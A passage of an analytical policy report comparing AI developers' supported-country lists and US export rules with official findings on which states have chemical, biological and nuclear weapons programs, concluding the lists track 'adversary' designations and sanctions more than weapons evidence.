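Blocks work better against users who need a lot of access. A company that copies Claude through millions of exchanges needs thousands of accounts, and investigators can look for patterns in the repetitive traffic. Bans can interrupt the copying and make it more expensive, although Alibaba could apparently bear the cost, given its 151 million exchanges. A weapons team that asks only a few difficult questions leaves investigators much less evidence.

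The main objection to the restrictions is that a state program can run published models or use a competitor's service instead. Some of the users Anthropic caught were already doing this. The chikungunya platform used another company's model for questions that Claude would refuse. A Chinese researcher who used Claude to build software for attacking air defences also ran another model on an internal network. Mali's surveillance system ran entirely on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant who had built it. The Yemeni cell had built simulation software that worked offline.

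Yet these users went to considerable trouble to reach Claude, which suggests that the alternatives were not as good or as convenient. Alibaba has its own models and still wanted Claude's reasoning. If published models were just as useful to virologists, a platform that gave them covert access to American ones would have had little to sell. This is evidence that Claude was useful to them, but it doesn't show that losing Claude would stop a weapons program or even slow it much, particularly if its staff mainly wanted help with paperwork.

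Limiting access to approved users seems to work better than excluding countries. Anthropic has seen no attempt to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which is open to the public. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days while looking for a way to use an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to reach it failed. Anthropic can only report the attempts it knows about, but a developer with a few hundred approved customers can watch each customer far more closely than a developer with millions of accounts can.

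Anthropic drew a similar conclusion from the biological cases. It now believes that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological abilities is through trusted-user programs that check who users are and where they work. Those checks could also cover military laboratories in supported countries.

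## How the restrictions compare with each other and with actual weapons programs

Developers and the US government have drawn at least seven lines around who may use frontier models or the chips behind them.

| Restriction | Who draws the line | What it follows | What triggers it | Stated reason | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported-country lists | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, separately | Location | An account or request from an unlisted place | OpenAI gives none. Google cites local regulations and its AI principles. Anthropic cites legal, regulatory and security risks | The developer, at any time |
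| Anthropic's ownership rule (2025) | Anthropic | Ownership or control | A customer controlled from an excluded country | Pressure from authoritarian governments, military use, distillation, competition | Anthropic, at any time |
| Diffusion rule (2025, never enforced, now repealed) | BIS | Headquarters and destination | Exports of advanced chips or of the largest closed models' weights | Weapons of mass destruction, military systems, cyberattacks, surveillance | BIS, by publishing a new rule |
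| Order of 12 June 2026 (lifted 30 June) | The commerce secretary | Nationality and destination | Giving a foreigner access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Possible use by foreign military intelligence | The commerce secretary, by letter |
| Annex A (26 June 2026) | The commerce secretary | Approval | A US organisation's use of Mythos 5 | Anthropic's progress on safeguards, but no criteria for choosing organisations | The commerce secretary, "at any time" |
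| Project Glasswing (2026) | Anthropic, after working with the government | Approval | An organisation's use of Mythos Preview | Giving defenders of important software a head start | Anthropic |
| Remote-access rule (November 2026) | BIS | Headquarters of the customer's ultimate parent | Chips for data centres that supply large amounts of computing to such customers | Stopping companies from getting around chip controls | BIS, by publishing a new rule |

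Five of the rules depend on location, ownership, headquarters or nationality, so a company or official can apply them without knowing whether a government has a weapons program. Decisions about the two approval lists could take weapons programs into account, but neither Anthropic nor Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said they did.

The restrictions also differ in how they apply to the same person. OpenAI and Google would let a toxicologist at a Sudanese government laboratory use their APIs, while Anthropic would refuse her. Under the June order, she would have needed the same licence as a toxicologist in Stockholm. The diffusion rule put her employer in the most restricted group because Sudan is under a US arms embargo. None of these outcomes depended on chemical weapons, although the United States accuses Sudan of using them in 2024.

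### Which states have weapons programs

The states with nuclear arsenals are easy to identify. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, lists nine, with an estimated total of 12,187 warheads in January 2026.

Chemical and biological programs are much harder to confirm. Nearly every state has joined the two treaties that ban them, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention, so a government with a program has a strong reason to hide it. The US government publishes its own judgments of which states are violating the treaties. The biological findings below come from the US State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), which covers 2024. The chemical findings come mainly from the department's *Condition (10)(C)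 Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2024), which covers 2023.

The department defines a state biological warfare program as an effort, approved by the country's leaders, to acquire, develop or keep biological agents for possible use as weapons. It says that only North Korea and Russia have one now. It believes China had a program from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, and worries about toxin research at Chinese military medical institutions today. It thinks Iran still intends to do offensive research, but doesn't know whether Iran's leaders have ordered anyone to stay ready to make biological weapons.

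In 2024 the department certified that Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria were breaking the Chemical Weapons Convention. It could not certify that China was complying, partly because scientists at a Chinese military institute had expressed interest in military uses of drugs such as fentanyl. The department made no finding on North Korea, because that country never joined the convention.

In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Nicole Shampaine*, Shampaine (2025) told the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, that the United States had determined that Sudan used chemical weapons. In *Statement on Agenda Item 6 (f)*, the United States (2026) asked Sudan to declare any munitions and production facilities. The United States (2025) also told the OPCW that it still considered Iran to be in violation of the convention.

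All of these are accusations by one government, and outsiders can't check the intelligence behind them. The State Department found the United States in compliance with all its obligations. The Federation of American Scientists complained in *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* that an edition of the report from President Trump's first term offered little evidence for its claims. The accusation against Sudan calls for particular care. The United States bombed a Sudanese pharmaceutical plant in 1998 as a suspected chemical weapons factory, and independent experts then found no trace of weapons ingredients in soil samples, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*.

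Outside sources support some of the findings better than others. The Stockholm institute SIPRI says that concerns about compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention mainly involve Syria and Russia. In May 2026, SpaceWar carried a report that OPCW inspectors had found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions in Syria. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* accused Russia of "habitual use of prohibited chemicals" and called on Sudan to release the results of its own investigation. The cases against Iran and Myanmar depend much more on the US government's own claims.

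| State | Nuclear weapons | US finding, biological | US finding, chemical | Other evidence | OpenAI's list, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes | Concern | Compliance not certified | China declared a small past chemical program, and the OPCW has carried out over 500 inspections | Excluded |
| Iran | No | Concern | Violation | Leaked Iranian documents. Iran has renounced both kinds of weapon | Excluded |
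| North Korea | Yes | Violation | Not a party | South Korea believes it can make biological weapons, and many observers believe it has a large chemical stockpile | Excluded |
| Russia | Yes | Violation | Violation | The OPCW confirmed chemical agents in munitions from the front lines in Ukraine | Excluded |
| Syria | No | None | Violation | OPCW inspectors found undeclared munitions in 2026 | Excluded |
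| Cuba | No | None | None | Washington alleged a limited biological effort in 2003 but had no such finding in 2010 | Excluded |
| Belarus | No | None | None | None | Excluded |
| Venezuela | No | None | None | None | Excluded |
| Myanmar | No | None | Violation | Myanmar says it complies | Supported |
| Sudan | No | None | Use in 2024 | Britain is concerned about reports of use | Supported |
| Egypt | No | None | Not a party | Strong evidence of chemical use in the 1960s, present status unclear | Supported |
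| Israel | Yes | None | Not a party | Alleged past programs of both kinds, present status unclear | Supported |
| India | Yes | None | None | Destroyed its declared chemical stockpile by 2009 | Supported |
| Pakistan | Yes | None | None | None | Supported |
| France | Yes | None | None | None | Supported |
| United Kingdom | Yes | None | None | None | Supported |
| United States | Yes | Finds itself compliant | Finds itself compliant | Destroyed its declared chemical stockpile by 2023. Russia accuses it of biological weapons research | Supported |

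### Counting the matches

OpenAI's country exclusions are a poor guide to which states have nuclear weapons. Only three of the eight countries it excludes are nuclear-armed: China, North Korea and Russia. It does not exclude the other six nuclear-armed states.

OpenAI's restrictions match biological weapons findings much better, excluding all four states with an adverse US finding, although only two of those findings are of an existing program. On chemical weapons, OpenAI excludes four of the six accused states but serves Myanmar and Sudan. If North Korea's presumed stockpile counts, it excludes five of seven.

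The US government has made adverse findings on biological or chemical weapons against seven states, and OpenAI excludes five of them. That is far more than chance would produce, since eight countries drawn at random from the UN's 193 members would include about 0.3 of the seven on average (8 × 7 ÷ 193). But the US government also decides which states to sanction, so a company that excluded states the US government generally distrusts would produce a similar overlap without considering weapons.

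To separate the two explanations, the table below divides UN members by whether the US government names them as foreign adversaries and whether it has an adverse finding against them. The table counts the Maduro entry as Venezuela. Google's figures are from June 2026 and Anthropic's are from April.

| Group | OpenAI excludes | Google excludes | Anthropic excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign adversary with a chemical or biological finding (China, Iran, North Korea, Russia) | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
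| Foreign adversary without one (Cuba, Venezuela) | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Finding, but not a foreign adversary (Myanmar, Sudan, Syria) | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Nuclear-armed, with neither (France, India, Israel, Pakistan, United Kingdom, United States) | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| All other UN members | 1 of 178 | 2 of 178 | 12 of 178 |

OpenAI's exclusions match the foreign-adversary list more closely than they match weapons findings. OpenAI excludes both adversaries that have no weapons finding, and serves two of the three states that have a finding but are not adversaries. It also excludes Hong Kong and Macau, which the foreign-adversary list includes under China. Belarus and Syria are the only countries it excludes that are not on that list. OpenAI has never said it used the list, which officials wrote for a different purpose, but no other official list matches its exclusions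 as closely.

Google's numbers are too small and too mixed to favour either explanation. Anthropic's list is the most suggestive of a link with weapons programs because it excludes all seven accused states, but it also excludes fourteen others, most of them poor African countries that nobody accuses of having a weapons program.

The Commerce Department's weapons groups fit OpenAI's list less well. All eight excluded countries are in D:3, the chemical and biological group, but OpenAI serves 27 of that group's 36 members, including Egypt, Israel and Vietnam. Six of the eight are among the ten countries in D:2, the nuclear group, but D:2 leaves out China and includes Cuba, which has no nuclear weapons. Seven of the eight are in D:4, the missile group, but OpenAI serves 13 of its 21 members.

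Being in one of these groups is weak evidence that a country has a weapons program. Belarus and Venezuela are in all three, but the State Department's reports contain no finding that either has biological or chemical weapons.

### Myanmar and Sudan

The seriousness of OpenAI's two chemical mismatches depends on what counts as a program. The US complaint about Myanmar concerns shells the country made in the 1980s and filled with sulfur mustard, a blistering agent. Most of the original buildings still stand near Tonbo, and the US worries that a stockpile may remain there. Myanmar (2026) told the OPCW that it fully complies with the Chemical Weapons Convention. The State Department found no evidence that Myanmar broke its nuclear commitments in 2024, though it still complains that Myanmar is secretive about its past nuclear work.

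Myanmar may have a state weapons program if the term includes keeping old weapons. But its factory from the 1980s is weak evidence that its scientists might want a chatbot's help with a new nerve agent. Leaving Myanmar out would improve OpenAI's record to five of six.

Sudan is harder to set aside, because it is accused of actually using chemical weapons, and recently. OpenAI may serve Sudan for an ordinary reason, such as the benefits to Sudanese students and businesses. But a company that used its country list to keep chatbots away from chemical weapons programs would at least have had to reconsider Sudan after the American determination.

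### The four tests

Four predictions follow from the claim that access lists, rather than safety frameworks, determine which states developers and officials treat as dangerous.

It predicts that the frameworks name no states, and they don't. The claim passes, but this was always the easiest of the tests.

It also predicts that the lists match known weapons programs. The lists overlap heavily with US findings on chemical and biological weapons, but only slightly with the countries that have nuclear arsenals. The Commerce Department's groups allow a finer comparison because many countries are in some groups but not others. Nine countries are under the arms embargo but in none of the weapons groups. Another 21 UN members are in a weapons group but not under the embargo.

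Anthropic excludes seven of the nine embargoed countries and only one of the 21 others, Yemen. That is strong evidence that its list follows something close to the arms embargo. OpenAI and Google serve all 30 countries, so the comparison doesn't show what their restrictions are based on.

The prediction that lists change as models become more dangerous has the least support. OpenAI and Anthropic exclude the same UN members as they did around August 2024, when their models were much weaker.

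The lists did not match the evidence about weapons either. The US accusation against Sudan became public in 2025, but OpenAI still served the country in June 2026. Anthropic had excluded Sudan since at least August 2024, so it can't have been responding to the accusation. In Syria, Bashar al-Assad's government, which had used chemical weapons, fell in December 2024. Its successors backed the OPCW's search for what was left, but OpenAI continued to exclude the country. The remaining munitions are dangerous, but a government that helps inspectors find them is a poor example of a state weapons program.

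In the forum thread *Request to Review and Enable OpenAI Services Access for Users in Syria*, a user argued that OpenAI should open its services in Syria because the sanctions had ended. In a later thread, *OpenAI availability in Syria*, someone replied to a similar request that availability also depends on "legal, compliance, and operational requirements". The reply doesn't appear to be official.

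Lutnick's June order responded to a new hacking capability and covered every foreign country, so it can't show which weapons programs he had in mind.

Lastly, if the claim is right, the stated reasons for the restrictions should concern weapons. The developers' reasons mostly do not, since none of those in the first table mentions weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic did not argue that distillation is a weapons risk until after it had banned Chinese AI companies. The government's record fits the claim better. BIS put weapons of mass destruction near the front of its case for the diffusion rule, although it then sorted countries largely by how much it trusted them with technology.

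### Are the lists a working definition of an adversary program?

The claim that country restrictions decide which states' weapons programs count is strongest when it covers only states that are both hostile to the United States and suspected of illegal weapons. OpenAI's service to Britain, France and Israel is then no objection, because nobody at an American company would call the British nuclear deterrent an adversary program. All three developers exclude the four states that meet both conditions: China, Iran, North Korea and Russia.

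Country rules can also reach the kind of work that worries arms-control officials. One of the two toxin researchers whom Anthropic banned under its regional rules was studying animal venoms, and the State Department lists Chinese institutions' research on animal venoms among its reasons for not certifying China's compliance. Anthropic didn't name the researcher's country, and scientists in many places study venoms to make medicines, so the overlap doesn't show that the researcher was in China or working on weapons.

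No developer seems to have defended this view in public. BIS came closest in May 2025, when it told exporters to treat an AI customer based in an arms-embargoed country as a warning sign of possible weapons work.

OpenAI's country restrictions depend almost entirely on which states are considered "adversaries", and its list could be the same if the company had not considered chemical or biological weapons at all. OpenAI treats Cuba, which has no current weapons finding, the same as North Korea, and it treats Sudan the same as Sweden.

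The State Department's 2025 report says China is probably capable of using "publicly available" AI tools to advance work with biological weapons applications, a rare official judgment about AI and a named country's possible weapons work. A supported-country list doesn't cover such tools, which include published models.

### Are they only sanctions compliance and business?

The Syrian users assume roughly this when they argue that OpenAI should give them access now that the sanctions have ended. Lu's account of OpenAI's withdrawal from China, which stresses the company's commercial incentives, also gives this view some support.

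The view explains three facts that concern about weapons programs doesn't. The lists cover weak models as well as strong ones, and Anthropic's old exclusions in Ukraine followed the American embargo. The three companies disagree about Sudan, Myanmar and Venezuela, where each had to weigh revenue against trouble.

It also fits the capability thresholds, which never cite the lists.

The explanation goes too far if it leaves out security altogether. Anthropic names security among its reasons, and no embargo required it to refuse a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. The lists can also affect weapons risk even though they don't affect the thresholds. Anthropic's two bans on toxin researchers removed some risk, whatever the lawyers intended when they wrote the regional rules.

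### Or do they rightly answer a separate question?

A developer has to find out what a model can do and then decide who may use it. On this view, the thresholds are for the first task and access rules are for the second, and neither should be expected to serve for both. After testing the model, the developer may reasonably consider factors that no laboratory test can measure, such as the pressure a government could put on a customer.

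Anthropic comes closest to holding this view, because it organises its own documents this way. Its thresholds are defined by skills and resources, its regional policy is defined by location and ownership, and neither depends on the other. Anthropic also prefers to offer its most advanced biological abilities through trusted-user programs, which goes further because access then depends on the measured capability.

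This reading describes the approval lists well, but it fits the country lists less well because they apply to every model whatever its test results. A developer that decided access after measuring danger might let a schoolteacher in Havana use an old, weak model and keep the strongest one from a Sudanese military laboratory. OpenAI's list does the opposite. The country lists do determine who may use a model, but they do so once for all models, and the evidence doesn't fully support the word "rightly".

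### The view from outside Washington

A government that distrusts the United States would list different programs as dangerous. Russia has accused the United States of biological weapons research at American-funded laboratories near Russia and China, including one in Tbilisi. The US Defense Department denied the accusation. China, Iran, Russia and Syria have also jointly defended a government's right to use toxic chemicals for law enforcement, after a majority at the OPCW rejected the use of aerosols that act on the central nervous system. Part of the American case against China and Iran concerns such chemicals, so the parties disagree about the rule as well as the facts.

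Developers outside the United States also start from different laws. Mistral, a French company, has to follow European sanctions, which overlap with the American ones on Russia and Iran but include no general embargo on Cuba. An EU regulation from 1996 forbids European companies from complying with some American sanctions on Cuba. If Mistral based its country list on its home law alone, it could offer its models in Cuba, where OpenAI does not, and that difference would not be evidence about Cuban weapons.

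Country lists matter less for Mistral and for DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China, because these companies have published the weights of many of their models. A laboratory in Tehran or Pyongyang that has the hardware can run those models without an account.

Excluded states can also help one another. The State Department notes that Russia and North Korea agreed in a 2024 treaty to cooperate in fields including biology and artificial intelligence. These are the two states it says have offensive biological weapons programs. American companies exclude both, but no American list controls the AI help that Russia might give North Korea under the treaty.

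China may also be becoming more restrictive. *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026) reported in July that the American and Chinese governments were both tightening control over frontier models, and that governments increasingly wanted a say in when companies release them, who may use them and which abilities to restrict. This need not mean a Chinese ban on foreign users, since a government can tighten control by reviewing releases at home. If Beijing does start to choose which foreigners may use Chinese models, it could exclude American laboratories, and a weapons program in a country that both governments distrust would have fewer services available.
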